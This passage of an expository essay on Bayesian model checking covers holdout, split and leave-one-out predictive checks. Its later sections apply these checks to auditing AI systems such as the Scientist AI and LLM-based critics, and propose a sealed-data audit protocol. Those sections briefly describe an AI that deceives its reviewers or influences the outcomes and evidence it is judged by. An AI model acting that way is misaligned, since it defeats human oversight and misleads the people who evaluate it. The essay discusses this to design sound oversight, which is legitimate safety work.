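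The paper also analyzes real data on heart surgery for children under one year old at twelve English hospitals, from the public inquiry into the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The model assumed that the hospitals' underlying death rates came from a common beta distribution. The discrepancy was the highest death rate among the twelve, which was Bristol's. The partial p-value was 0.00 to two decimals, but the posterior predictive p-value was 0.23, which would have given a reviewer who relied on it no reason to look at Bristol.

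### Whether a point estimate can do better

In the heart surgery data, the plug-in p-value was 0.03. Bayarri and Castellanos recommended using the plug-in check instead of the posterior one when the partial check is too hard to compute. This is an odd recommendation from Bayesians, since the plug-in check ignores uncertainty about the parameters.

Gelman (2007), in *Comment*, replied that using point estimates "cannot in general be a good idea", because some problems have no good point estimate. He suspected that the plug-in check did well because it simulated new groups from the common distribution, whereas the posterior check simulated new observations from the same groups. A posterior predictive check can also simulate new groups while still averaging over the uncertainty about the common distribution. Gelman and colleagues had recommended this for hierarchical models in 1996.

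Bayarri and Castellanos answered that the plug-in check both uses the data twice and ignores uncertainty about the parameters, and that the second mistake partly cancels the first. When the data contradict the model, the plug-in and posterior predictive checks both simulate from distributions centered in the wrong place. But the plug-in simulations are less spread out, so an extreme observation still stands out somewhat. They cited a theorem by Robins and colleagues showing that ignoring uncertainty does not overcorrect for using the data twice in large samples.

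Their own results allow a partial test of Gelman's explanation, because they had also run a comparison version that uses point estimates but keeps the same groups.

| Dataset | Posterior, same groups | Point estimates, same groups | Point estimates, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated groups | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Twelve hospitals | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Most of the improvement came from simulating new groups, as Gelman suspected. Using point estimates made a smaller difference here, but it can matter more elsewhere, as in the example with ten observations, an outlier and no groups, where the plug-in p-value was 0.030 and the posterior p-value was 0.133. The comparison did not include the check Gelman recommended, with new groups and full uncertainty, so it does not show how much of the posterior check's failure could be avoided by choosing different replicates.

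### Recalibrating the p-value

Another repair keeps the posterior predictive p-value but works out how unusual it is. Hjort and colleagues do this with a second layer of simulation:

1. Draw θ from the prior and simulate a dataset with it.
2. Fit the model to this dataset and compute its posterior predictive p-value.
3. Repeat many times. The recalibrated p-value is the share of these simulated p-values that are at or below the real one.

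The result is uniform by construction if the prior and the model are both correct, but the analyst has to refit the model to every simulated dataset. With 1,000 datasets and 1,000 replicates for each, that means 1,000 extra fits and a million simulations.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. Hjort and colleagues work through an example with normal data, a normal prior on the mean θ, and a discrepancy that measures the distance between the sample mean and θ. As the data accumulate, the ordinary p-value tends to one half, while the recalibrated one comes to depend only on how many prior standard deviations separate the true mean from the prior mean. If that number exceeds 1.96, the recalibrated p-value ends up below 0.05, even if the data are perfectly normal. Hjort and colleagues consider this a strength because they want to test the prior and the model together. For a reviewer who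 only wants to know whether the fitted model predicts well, it is a false alarm. Gelman and Greenland had essentially the same disagreement over the observation of 500.

Robins and colleagues describe a version that simulates the datasets from the best-fitting parameters instead of the prior. It works with improper priors and depends less on the prior, but still requires many fits. They also suggest subtracting from the discrepancy its expected value under the fitted model. This removes the correlation with the parameter estimates, but the analyst must either re-estimate the parameters for each replicate or derive a correction by hand. In their large-sample setting, all these adjusted checks have the same power as the partial check, though in general recalibration does not restore lost power.

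An outside reviewer with only a file of simulated datasets could not carry out most of these repairs. They would need the model's equations and enough computing power to refit it, or a modeller willing to do the extra fits.

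## The case for checking only on data the model has not seen

Setting some observations aside before fitting the model, then comparing the simulations with them, is a simpler way to avoid double use of data than any of these repairs. Moran and colleagues call this a *holdout predictive check*. A reviewer needs the same file of simulated datasets as before, plus some real data that the modeller did not use.

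### How the holdout check works

1. Split the data into two parts, yᵒᵇˢ and yⁿᵉʷ.
2. Fit the model to yᵒᵇˢ only.
3. Simulate many datasets from the fitted model, each the same size as yⁿᵉʷ.
4. Compute the discrepancy d for yⁿᵉʷ and for every simulated dataset.

The p-value has the same definition as before, with the held-out data in place of the data used for fitting:

p = Pr(d(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ d(yⁿᵉʷ) | yᵒᵇˢ, yⁿᵉʷ)

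The first ten of the twenty ones and zeros from the first section can be used to predict the last ten. The first ten contain five ones, so the posterior is Beta(6, 6) and the replicates average five ones. The real last ten contain only two. About 12% of replicates have two or fewer, so the result is not alarming, but this check could have failed, unlike the check on all twenty observations. The last ten also switch value only once, while replicates average 4.2 switches and 4.6% of them have one or none.

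Moran and colleagues prove that, under standard technical conditions, the holdout check is calibrated in large samples for any approximately normal discrepancy. The held-out discrepancy differs from the fitted model's prediction for two independent reasons: new data vary, and the parameter estimates contain errors. The check is calibrated because the replicates vary for the same two reasons and by the same amounts. In the notation of the last section, τ² changes from (1 − r²)/(1 + r²) to (1 + r²)/(1 + r²), which equals 1 for any correlation r between the discrepancy and the parameter estimates.

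The theorem does not cover some useful discrepancies, such as chi-squared, whose p-values were nevertheless close to uniform in simulations. Dutta and Moran have since extended the holdout check to generative neural networks, using a three-way split of the data.

### A normal model for Cauchy data

To compare the checks, Moran and colleagues use a model that is badly wrong. The model is a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation σ, but the data come from a Cauchy distribution, which has a single central peak but produces extreme values so often that it has no mean. The average of a thousand Cauchy observations varies as much as a single observation does. They use the sample mean as the discrepancy.

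The ordinary check again gives a p-value of about one half. Both recalibrated checks compare it with the p-values of simulated datasets, which are also all about one half. These p-values differ only because the analyst estimates each one from a finite number of simulations, so recalibration just ranks simulation noise. The recalibrated p-value is therefore uniform whether the data are normal or Cauchy, and the model fails 5% of the time in either case, even though it is wrong for Cauchy data.

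The holdout check in effect compares the means of the two halves. If each half has *n* normal observations, the difference between their means has a variance of 2σ²/n, which is the variance the check uses. With Cauchy data the difference does not shrink as *n* grows, but the variance the check uses still does, so the probability of rejecting the model tends to one. If σ is 1 and the prior is vague, a two-sided check at the 5% level rejects the model 74% of the time with ten observations in each half, 91% with 100 and 99% with 10,000.

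The example favors the holdout check in two ways. First, the mean is an odd choice for detecting heavy tails, and Moran and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary check on the largest observation would have found the problem. Second, the model treats σ as known. If the analyst had estimated it, the extreme values would have inflated the estimate, the allowance would have stopped shrinking, and the holdout check would sometimes have missed the problem at any sample size.

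More generally, recalibration cannot separate right models from wrong ones when both produce the same p-values, because it changes only the scale on which the analyst reads those values.

### Overfitting

A model *overfits* when it follows chance patterns in the data used to fit it and therefore predicts new data badly. An ordinary check is poorly suited to detecting this, because an overfitted model reproduces the data it was fitted to very well.

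Moran and colleagues demonstrate this with a ridge regression, a linear regression whose prior pulls the coefficients towards zero. They fitted 100 coefficients to 50 simulated observations. With more coefficients than observations, the model can pass through every data point unless the prior prevents it. They varied the strength of the prior, used the chi-squared discrepancy, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

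The holdout p-values were roughly uniform when the prior was tight, but clustered near zero when it was loose and the coefficient estimates were poor. The ordinary p-value stayed close to one half throughout. The two recalibrated versions varied more, but they did not reject the overfitted models either. Box's prior predictive check, which also avoids reusing the data, was the only other check to reject them, and it began to do so only at looser priors than the holdout check did.

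The simulated data came from a linear model with normal errors, so the fault lay in the prior, not in the form of the model. Finding this failure is useful to a reviewer who cares about predictions, but a reviewer who wants to test a theory could mistake it for evidence against the theory.

The second study used 100,000 *New York Times* articles and a topic model, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. After learning the topics, the researchers split each of 1,000 documents in half. They used the words in one half to estimate the document's mix of topics and those in the other half to check the model, with the likelihood of the words as the discrepancy. As the number of topics rose to 1,000, the ordinary p-value stayed near one half, but the holdout check began to reject the model beyond 200 topics.

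Neither check rejected models with very few topics. Moran and colleagues compare this result to earlier work on mixture models, where a model with too few components spreads its predictions widely to cover the data, so the real data seldom look extreme. A holdout check can therefore be better at catching a model that is too flexible than one that is too simple.

The holdout check can still detect a model of the wrong form. In a third study, the researchers fitted a linear model with two hidden factors to 1,000 observations from a nonlinear process. The holdout check rejected the model 63.2% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary check.

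### One split or many

Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, arrived independently at the same method, which they call a *single split check*. They also worked out what it can miss. If the best-fitting version of the model gets the average value of the discrepancy wrong, the power tends to one as the data accumulate. If it gets the average right, the power levels off, however much data there are. For a two-sided check at the 5% level, the limit is

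power → 2Φ(−1.96/ρ)

In the simplest cases, ρ is the true standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by the standard deviation that the model implies.

Suppose an analyst fits a Poisson distribution to counts and uses the mean as the discrepancy. The model can match any mean, so the check can detect misfit only through the variance. By the formula, it detects a variance five times too large 38% of the time and one 201 times too large 89% of the time. If the true variance is half the variance under the model, the power is below 1%, because the two halves of the data then differ less than the model predicts, and the check detects only differences that are too large.

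The *divided split check* deals with this by repeating the comparison:

1. Divide the data into *k* separate groups.
2. Run a single split check within each group.
3. Test whether the *k* p-values are uniform, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and a uniform one.

The p-values pile up near 0 and 1 if the true variance is too large for the model and gather around one half if it is too small. The test can detect either pattern. In simulations with up to 50,000 counts, the power of the divided check reached 1 for every wrong variance Li and Huggins tried, except a variance only 10% below the Poisson value. The ordinary check on the mean had no power in any of these cases.

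The three checks ranked in the same order on records of 327,346 flights from New York in 2013. The model was a geometric distribution, which has a single parameter and could not reproduce the long delays. The discrepancy was the reciprocal of the average delay, which the fitted model matches almost automatically. On subsets of 500 to 5,000 flights, the ordinary check never detected the model's failure. The single check detected it about half the time at every size, and the divided check soon detected it every time as the subsets grew.

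The analyst has to choose how to split the data. Li and Huggins recommend using 50% to 70% for fitting when the dataset is small for the model. A more extreme split leaves too little data either to estimate the parameters or to measure the discrepancy. They suggest that the number of groups in a divided check grow slightly more slowly than the square root of the sample size, which gives about 65 groups of 77 for 5,000 observations. With many more groups, each is too small for its p-value to be reliably uniform, and correct models fail too often. Having far fewer groups leaves few p-values for the uniformity test. On Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, the rule gives seven groups of about nine, and none of the five discrepancies produced a p-value below 0.2.

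When data are grouped, as patients are by hospital, an analyst can hold out whole groups to test the model's assumptions about how groups differ, or some observations from every group to test its assumptions about variation within groups. In simulations where the group means were not normally distributed, holding out whole groups detected the fault far more often than the ordinary check did.

### Leaving out one observation at a time

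Leave-one-out checks give up far less data than a split in half. For each observation, the analyst fits the model to all the others and computes the predicted probability of a value no larger than the one left out. If the model is right, these probabilities should be close to uniform between 0 and 1. Refitting the model for every observation would be slow, but the analyst can usually approximate the results by reweighting draws from the posterior given all the data.

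However, the resulting values depend on one another. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, note that statisticians have known this since 1992 and have mostly disregarded it. Each observation is left out of one fit and included in all the others. In a normal model with an unknown mean and a flat prior, the differences between the left-out observations and their predicted means always sum to zero. Some observations must therefore lie above their predictions and others below, so the values are spread more evenly than independent draws would be.

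Standard tests of uniformity assume independence. They expect more irregularity than a correct model produces, so they reject too rarely. This makes them less likely to detect a wrong model as well. (The divided split check can use such a test because its groups share no observations.)

Tesso and Vehtari prove that the correlation between any two values shrinks as 1/n, but that the overall dependence grows with the complexity of the model. This dependence matters most when the effective number of parameters is large relative to the number of observations. They simulated 5,000 datasets of 500 observations from a correct model and applied standard tests with a target rejection rate of 5%. The Anderson–Darling test rejected 3.2% of the time when the fitted curve was fairly simple and 0.4% when it was very flexible. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test never rejected more than 0.2% of the time, even with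 750 observations.

Their remedy gives each leave-one-out value its own p-value, which is small when the value is close to 0 or 1. It then combines the p-values:

T = (1/n) Σᵢ tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π)

The analyst compares T with a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails are an advantage here. A very large average nearly always comes from a few enormous terms, so correlations among the terms barely affect how often it occurs. This version rejected correct models between 4.7% and 5.2% of the time in every setting. A second version, the paper's recommended default, sorts the values before testing them, and its rate ranged from 0.4% to 6.8%. A third works with ranks and suits discrete values.

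Tesso and Vehtari measured power by fitting normal models to simulated datasets of 250 observations in 50 groups, with 5,000 datasets for each kind of fault. The new tests had much more power than the standard ones. They also generally detected heavy tails and skewness more often than uniform parametrization checks, which rejected correct models 6% to 11% of the time in the earlier simulations. The first version had the largest gain, in detecting heavy tails. None of the new tests could detect tails much lighter than the model's. Light tails keep the leave-one-out values away from 0 and 1, and in the first version a value in the middle never has a small p-value.

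### What splitting costs

Fitting the model to fewer observations makes its predictions less precise and gives the prior more influence. Li and Huggins tested the second effect with a prior that put the true parameter at its 95th percentile. They measured the prior's weight as an equivalent number of observations. The single split check rejected too many correct models once the prior made up a tenth of the total information. The divided check, which fits the model to much smaller groups, did so once the prior made up a hundredth.

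The result also depends on the split, so two reviewers who divide the same data differently may reach different verdicts. The calibration theorem does not rule this out, because it describes how p-values behave over many datasets and splits. A reviewer could also try several splits and report the one they like best. Fixing the split in advance prevents this. Averaging the p-values over many splits makes the result more stable, but the average is no longer calibrated, because an average of uniform p-values tends to lie closer to one half. An early version of the holdout check averaged over new datasets in a similar way, and Li and Huggins showed that it was not calibrated.

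Some discrepancies need the whole dataset. An analyst cannot count switches in a sequence, or find its longest run of zeros, after removing half of the observations at random. In the coin example, the analyst could count switches only because the split kept neighbouring observations together.

Time series are harder still, because the theorems assume independent observations. If each day resembles the day before, a model can predict a held-out day from its neighbours without being able to forecast next month. Li and Huggins therefore distinguish *interpolation*, which holds out short stretches throughout the series, from *extrapolation*, which holds out the end. They fitted a more elaborate model of the flight delays, with effects for month, weekday and distance. Its p-value was 0.63 for interpolation and 0.000 for extrapolation. A model of daily births in the United States from 1969 to 1988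 reproduced many of the correlations between nearby days when filling gaps, but none of them when predicting the later years. The right split depends on how the analyst will use the model. The analyst can also predict each observation from the ones before it, adding the actual observation to the data before predicting the next.

### When the full data do better

Defenders of the ordinary check reply that splitting the data wastes information. If the discrepancy is uncorrelated with the parameter estimates, the ordinary check is already calibrated, and it uses every observation. Moran and colleagues accept this but object that analysts often cannot tell how strong that correlation is.

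The table uses the large-sample formulas from the last section to show how much the choice of check matters. It assumes that the holdout check splits the data in half and that the fault is the same as before, one that a calibrated check on all the data would detect 80% of the time.

| Correlation r | Power of ordinary check, all data | Power of holdout check, half held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 55% |
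| 0.5 | 64% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 14% |

The ordinary check has more power than the holdout check until the correlation reaches about 0.77. Above that, the ordinary check soon becomes useless, while the holdout check keeps a little power. The defenders are right when the discrepancy is well chosen, and the critics are right when the fit largely determines it, as with the mean in the Cauchy example. A reviewer who does not know the correlation has a reason to prefer the holdout check, because it rejects a correct model 5% of the time in every row.

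Simulations also support the defenders' point. In one of the grouped-data experiments by Li and Huggins, the observations within each group had twice the variance that the model assumed. The discrepancy was the 75th percentile of each group, averaged over the groups. The ordinary check detected the fault more often than any of the split checks.

*Posterior predictive checks for gravitational-wave populations* (2026) reports a less favourable result for splitting. The researchers simulated a catalogue of 70 black-hole mergers in which the spins mostly pointed along the orbital axis, in one direction or the other, and fitted a model with a single peak. The split check, with 35 events in each part, was the worst of the checks they tried at detecting the error, and they advise against using it on catalogues of the current size.

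Changing the quantity they compared helped much more. Astronomers usually compare the inferred true directions of the spins, but when measurements are noisy, these inferences largely reflect the model. The researchers instead compared the best-fitting direction for each signal, which does not depend on the population model. In one simulation with substantial noise, using all 70 events, the change reduced the p-value for the share of spins near the axis from 0.144 to less than 0.001. With fully realistic noise, no check detected the error.

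However, this was not a clean test of the holdout check. The researchers applied the split only to the inferred directions, which have the same problem no matter how the data are divided. They also drew a new random split for every simulation, so their p-value was an average over splits.

On Newcomb's measurements, each method finds something the other misses. Li and Huggins fitted a normal distribution to them and computed two-sided p-values. For the 95th percentile, the ordinary check gave 0.010 and the single split check gave 0.762. For the standard deviation, the ordinary check gave 0.944 and the split check gave 0.000. One measurement lies far below the rest and inflates the standard deviation of whichever half contains it, so the two halves differ in spread. The ordinary check misses this because the same measurement inflates both the real standard deviation and the simulated ones.

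## The case for auditing an AI's theories by their predictions

A holdout check is attractive for AI systems whose inference nobody can follow, because it does not depend on how the modeller fitted the model. The idea of a *predictive audit*, which tests a model's predictions against observations without examining its inference or reasoning, predates these systems.

### Judging a forecaster by the forecasts

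In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), the statistician Philip Dawid set out what he called the prequential approach to statistics, a name that combines "predictive" and "sequential". In *Prequential Analysis*, a tutorial for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, he imagines that someone has sold us a method for learning regularities in a sequence of data. We test it by having it forecast each observation before we see it, then comparing the forecasts with what happened.

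Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, turn this into a rule called the *weak prequential principle*. A test of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes, not on the strategy that produced the forecasts. The forecaster may not have a strategy. A weather forecaster, for example, might just name a chance of rain each day.

*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) illustrates the principle with 2,820 forecasts that a weather forecaster in Chicago made between 1972 and 1976. One checks them by grouping the forecasts by stated probability and counting how often the event occurred in each group. The forecasts were well calibrated, and showing this required no knowledge of how the forecaster made them.

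The twenty ones and zeros from the first section show how such tests work. Suppose a forecaster uses the coin model with its uniform prior, and gives a probability for each observation before seeing it. After *k* ones in *m* tosses, the forecast probability of another one is (k + 1)/(m + 2). A simple test of calibration compares the outcomes xᵢ with the forecasts pᵢ:

Z = Σᵢ (xᵢ − pᵢ) / √(Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

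In a long sequence of correct forecasts, Z is approximately standard normal whatever model the forecaster used. Dawid and Vovk call this kind of independence from the model the *strong prequential principle*, and it lets a reviewer judge significance without knowing the model. In the example, the expected number of ones under the forecasts was 9.8 and the actual number was seven. Z is −1.3, which is unremarkable.

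Dawid and Vovk also describe a betting test, in which a gambler starts with £1 and makes only bets the forecaster should consider fair. In effect, the gambler issues rival probabilities. After each observation, the gambler's capital is multiplied by the probability the gambler gave to the observed outcome, divided by the probability the forecaster gave it.

Suppose the gambler gives the first toss even odds and, on each later toss, gives a 75% chance to a repeat of the previous value. After the twenty observations, the £1 has become £127. If the forecasts were right, the chance of ever reaching that sum would be at most one in 127. The forecasts were acceptable on average but missed the clumps. A gambler who bet on switches with the same confidence would have lost nearly everything, so the result means little unless the gambler chose the strategy in advance. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Prequential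 probability* (2009), a later paper of the same title, proves that testing by betting is equivalent to the classical approach, which looks for events that should have probability zero.

Predictive checks do not automatically satisfy the weak principle. Dawid and Vovk point out that an ordinary significance level violates the principle because it depends on the model's probabilities for data that never occurred. A reviewer can satisfy it by treating the whole held-out dataset as a single outcome. The forecast is then the distribution of simulated datasets, and the p-value depends only on that forecast and the real data. This does not work for the ordinary posterior predictive check, because the forecaster has already seen the outcome.

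In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid called his idea "a rather vague principle" and said it was more of a meta-principle. It is a rule for grading forecasts already made, and it does not imply that looking inside the forecaster is useless.

### Readable theories and an opaque scorer

The principle is most useful when the forecaster is a neural network, because the reviewer may have little else to judge it by. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system of this kind, the *Scientist AI*, designed to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. The paper proposes using it for scientific research and to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

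The 2025 plan has two parts. A *world model* generates theories, written as logical statements in natural or formal language, and outputs a posterior over them:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The prior falls exponentially with the length of the theory. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than another must make the data about 1,000 times as probable to get the same posterior weight.

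The second part, the *inference machine*, answers questions. Ideally it would use the posterior predictive distribution, averaging over theories as the coin example averaged over values of θ. But nobody can list all the theories, and even one theory can be hard to compute with. For example, it may be easy to say how probable wet grass is if it rains, but working backwards from wet grass to rain requires considering snow, sprinklers and every other cause. The plan is therefore to train a neural network to approximate the answers.

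Bengio and colleagues compare the theories and the network that computes answers from them to the game of Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large neural network. They expect the theories to be readable, but many of the network's direct answers to remain uninterpretable. They write that the inference machinery "does not need to be as interpretable" as the causal structure it works from. Users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but the same system would produce them.

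The network may also help to set the weights of the theories. Calculating how probable real observations are under a theory usually requires averaging over everything the theory leaves unstated, which is again too much to do exactly. Bengio and colleagues say that the inference machine may estimate this probability. It would then be an *opaque scorer*, a neural network that estimates how probable data are under a readable theory but whose own workings are not readable.

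Suppose two theories are equally long, and the data are four times as probable under the first. The first theory should have a weight of 80%. If the network underestimates that theory's likelihood by a factor of 20, its weight falls to 17%, and reading the two theories would not reveal the mistake. We should expect errors in this direction, because the network will tend to underestimate the likelihood of theories that take a lot of computation to use. Bengio and colleagues see an advantage in this. For large molecules, it would favour the approximate theories of chemistry over the equations of quantum physics, which take too much computation to solve.

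A reviewer who only reads the theories cannot tell a useful approximation from a bad error. The reviewer can tell them apart by checking their predictions if the two theories disagree about something observable.

### What changed in 2026

LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio now works, published a revised design in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the inference machine with a *Predictor*, which estimates the probability that one statement is true given others. Each statement is a variable that is either true or false. One of the paper's examples is whether it rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030.

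The training data distinguish direct observations from reports that someone made a claim. For example, it is a fact that the Flat Earth Society published a certain sentence, but the Predictor has to estimate whether that sentence is true.

A second trained model, the *Explainer*, proposes unobserved statements that could help answer a question, as a proof sketch can help someone judge a conjecture. The Predictor estimates whether these statements are true, and the system averages over the possibilities. It can also show the statements to the user as an explanation.

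The mathematics still includes theories, with each causal model as an additional true-or-false variable that has its own posterior weight. But the new design has no separate component that outputs a posterior over theories. The Explainer chooses which statements to consider, and the Predictor supplies all their probabilities. The Predictor, which is opaque, has therefore become more important.

The new design is simpler to audit in one respect, because its forecasts are probabilities of yes-or-no statements and the calibration and betting tests apply directly to them. However, the auditor can score only forecasts about statements whose truth eventually becomes known. Bengio and colleagues class people's intentions and beliefs as unobservable, so the auditor cannot score forecasts about them. They also concede that black-box behaviour is poor evidence for one of the properties their safety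 argument requires.

### Language models as critics

Choosing the discrepancy takes much of the skill in a predictive check, and language models can already do some of this work. Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, used them to automate Box's loop, the cycle of building a model, fitting it and criticising it. The language model writes each statistical model as a probabilistic program, which existing software can fit. This is easier to review than the Scientist AI, because the theory is readable and the inference is standard.

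Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, then built a specialised critic, which works in three steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments) reads a description of the dataset and the code of the statistical model. It sees neither the data nor the model's predictions.
2. It writes 24 discrepancies as short Python functions. One of them, for a model of household radon, compares the spread of measurements taken in basements with the spread of those taken on the first floor.
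3. Ordinary software computes a posterior predictive p-value for each discrepancy and adjusts it for the number of tests.

Li and colleagues first tried the critic on simulated data, where they knew whether the model was right. They paired the data either with the correct model or with one that lacked an important feature, such as a normal distribution for heavy-tailed data. They generated twenty datasets for each pairing. The critic detected more faults than a standard check on the mean and variance at every false alarm rate. For the heavy-tailed data, it proposed checking kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. The false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold, though twenty datasets per pairing give only a rough estimate of that rate.

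They then applied it to 36 pairs of real datasets and expert-written models from a public collection. A second language model used the criticisms to revise the statistical models. The revised model predicted left-out observations better than the original by more than two standard errors on 82% of the datasets, and the original predicted better by that margin on 6%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the revisions, because Li and colleagues kept the best of several attempts for each dataset.

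A comparison with a critic that read the probabilistic model's code but ran no tests is more informative. Revisions based on the tested criticisms did better than revisions based on the untested ones by more than two standard errors on 53% of the datasets, and worse by that margin on 29%. Testing helped, but a language model can evidently guess many of a probabilistic model's weaknesses from its code alone.

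Because the critic does not see the data, it sometimes misses obvious problems. In one case, it missed that the statistical model could predict negative values for a quantity that was never negative. In an audit, however, it is useful that the critic does not see the data. It cannot tailor a discrepancy to an oddity in the data, as Kruschke did to make a correct model fail, and the reviewer can finalize all the tests before anyone looks at the outcomes.

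More recent systems also choose what to observe next. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which combines language models with Bayesian experimental design, uses an earlier agent called Box's Apprentice as a baseline. In Box's Apprentice, a language model writes a statistical model, a critic inspects its posterior predictive fit and suggests revisions, and a separate language model call picks the next experiment. An auditor could use this last step to look for observations that rival theories predict differently.

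### Predictive p-values without an explicit posterior

All these critics rely on a statistical model with a posterior that software can sample from. A language model has no explicit posterior. It receives some examples in a prompt and continues the text.

Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, found a way to run a predictive check anyway. They treat the examples in the prompt as data, and the continuation as a draw from the posterior predictive distribution of an unstated Bayesian model. This requires the order of the examples not to matter, at least approximately. The check then works as follows:

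1. Put the real examples in the prompt and have the language model generate many more, each conditional on all the previous ones.
2. With this long list as the new prompt, generate a replicated dataset.
3. Use the language model's own probabilities to compute how improbable the replicated data and the held-out real data are, given the long prompt.
4. Repeat. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the replicated data are at least as improbable as the real data.

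The first step replaces drawing parameters from the posterior. In the coin example, if the forecaster kept generating tosses from its own forecasts, the share of ones would settle at some value, and that value would be a draw from the posterior for θ. Jesson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an infinitely long list would give exactly the posterior predictive p-value. They call the practical version, which uses a finite list, the *generative predictive p-value*, and leave the size of its error to future work.

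They tested the method on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, with between 4 and 64 examples in the prompt. The model did well at judging whether film reviews were positive and at sorting news stories by topic. It did little better than guessing at deciding whether two medical questions meant the same thing and whether one sentence followed from another. The p-values distinguished the two kinds of task with better than 50% accuracy at every threshold, which is a low standard. The check used only ten generated examples and 20 replicates, so a p-value below 0.05 means that no replicate was as improbable as the real data.

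In a separate test on numerical data, low p-values also went with larger prediction errors, so the method can help show when the prompt contains too few examples. This was true only of the version that generated the long list. A version that skips that step needs less computation and was less likely to reject tasks the model could do, but it did not help show when there were too few examples.

An auditor would want a different discrepancy from the one Jesson and colleagues use. Theirs is calculated from the reviewed model's own probabilities, so the auditor has to trust them. It also averages over the text of both the questions and the answers, so unfamiliar wording in the questions could make the model fail the check even if its answers are good. An auditor could instead count something simple in the answers, such as how many are "positive".

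### A protocol for a predictive audit

These methods could be combined into an audit of a theory proposed by an AI system:

1. A third party seals a set of observations that the AI has not seen. It publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, so that any later change would be obvious.
2. The AI commits to a written theory and to a sampler, a program that simulates datasets with the same size and layout as the sealed one. The developer freezes both.
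3. The reviewer reads the theory, writes the discrepancies as code and sets the thresholds for failure. A language model from another developer could suggest discrepancies.
4. The reviewer runs the sampler many times and computes the discrepancies for every simulated dataset.
5. The third party opens the sealed data, and the reviewer compares them with the simulations, using plots as well as p-values.
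6. The reviewer logs everything, including failed audits and theories that the developer withdrew.

The reviewer can use the readable theory to decide what to check. For example, if the theory treats observations as independent, the reviewer can count how often consecutive observations switch values. The reviewer does not assume that the sampler uses the written theory, which is a separate question.

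Testing many discrepancies requires more simulations. If a reviewer tests 24 of them and wants an overall false alarm rate of at most 5%, each should count as a failure only if its p-value is below about 0.002. With 1,000 simulated datasets, that means no more than two can be as extreme as the real one, so a careful reviewer would run several thousand.

The 2026 Predictor outputs probabilities, not datasets, so it would need a sampler built around it. The sampler could get the probability of the first statement from the Predictor, draw true or false with that probability, add the result to the context and repeat for the next statement. The order of the statements would not matter if the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they never will be, so the developer should fix the order in step 2.

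The sealed data could come from existing records or from events that have not happened yet. With existing records, the reviewer can check the predictions immediately, but it is hard to be sure that a system trained on much of the internet has never seen the records. Future events cannot be in the training data, but the reviewer has to wait for them, and publishing the forecasts might affect what happens.

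The log matters because a wrong theory can pass by luck. Suppose an audit detects a certain fault 55% of the time, the best rate for the holdout check in the last section's table. If the developer runs five audits on separate datasets, a theory with that fault has a 95% chance of passing at least one. A dataset the reviewer has already opened also cannot serve as sealed data for a revised theory.

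### Evidence that the AI did not write

The main argument for auditing an AI's predictions is that a reviewer can compare them with outcomes the AI does not control. If the AI is mistaken or deceptive, its explanations may be too. A more capable system may also write more convincing explanations, which would leave a reviewer who relies on them worse off as AI improves.

The reviewer also does not need to be as capable as the system to make the comparison. An amateur who cannot follow a Go champion's reasoning can still see who won the game. Similarly, counting switches in a dataset is equally easy whether the forecast came from a coin model or a network with a trillion parameters.

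One of the experiments with CriticAL suggests how much difference outside evidence can make. Li and colleagues simulated radon levels that depended on the floor of the house and the amount of uranium, and added two irrelevant columns, county and soil. The initial statistical model left out the floor. They compared two critics, each of which wrote twenty criticisms:

- The first saw the data and the model's predictions, and wrote its criticisms without testing them. These were mostly generic suggestions, and a second language model that followed them often added every available column, including the irrelevant ones.
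- The second was CriticAL, which kept only criticisms with a p-value below 0.01. Five survived, and four of them correctly identified the floor as the problem.

Both critics used a language model, and the one that had seen the data did worse. The improvement came from discarding criticisms that the data did not support. However, the experiment is small and concerns criticisms of a statistical model, not an AI's explanations of its own theory.

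A predictive audit also depends less on the system's design. Between 2025 and 2026, the Scientist AI changed from a posterior over theories to a Predictor that evaluates individual statements. A reviewer who had learned to inspect the first design would have had to start again. A predictive audit would need a new sampler but could keep the sealed data and most of the discrepancies.

The argument depends on how well the AI is separated from the outcomes. If the AI helped select the sealed data, or can influence the events it forecasts, it has partly shaped the evidence used to judge it. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues forbid developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after deployment, because this could reward a version for making the world easier to predict. Records that already existed when the AI made its forecasts avoid this problem, since no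 forecast can change them.

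## The case for inspecting the inference and the reasoning

A predictive audit tests a theory and its inference together. Critics who want to look inside the system argue that predictions alone do not show which is at fault. They add that some properties that make an AI system safe may never show up in the predictions a reviewer can score.

### Two faults that hide each other

Suppose 100 real observations have a standard deviation of 2, and so a variance of 4. An AI system proposes that they come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. With a vague prior, correct inference would give the mean a posterior variance of 1/100. But the system's inference is faulty too, and gives a variance of 3.

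The variance of a single prediction is therefore 3 + 1 = 4, which matches the real data. The table shows how the forecasts change if the developer repairs one fault or both.

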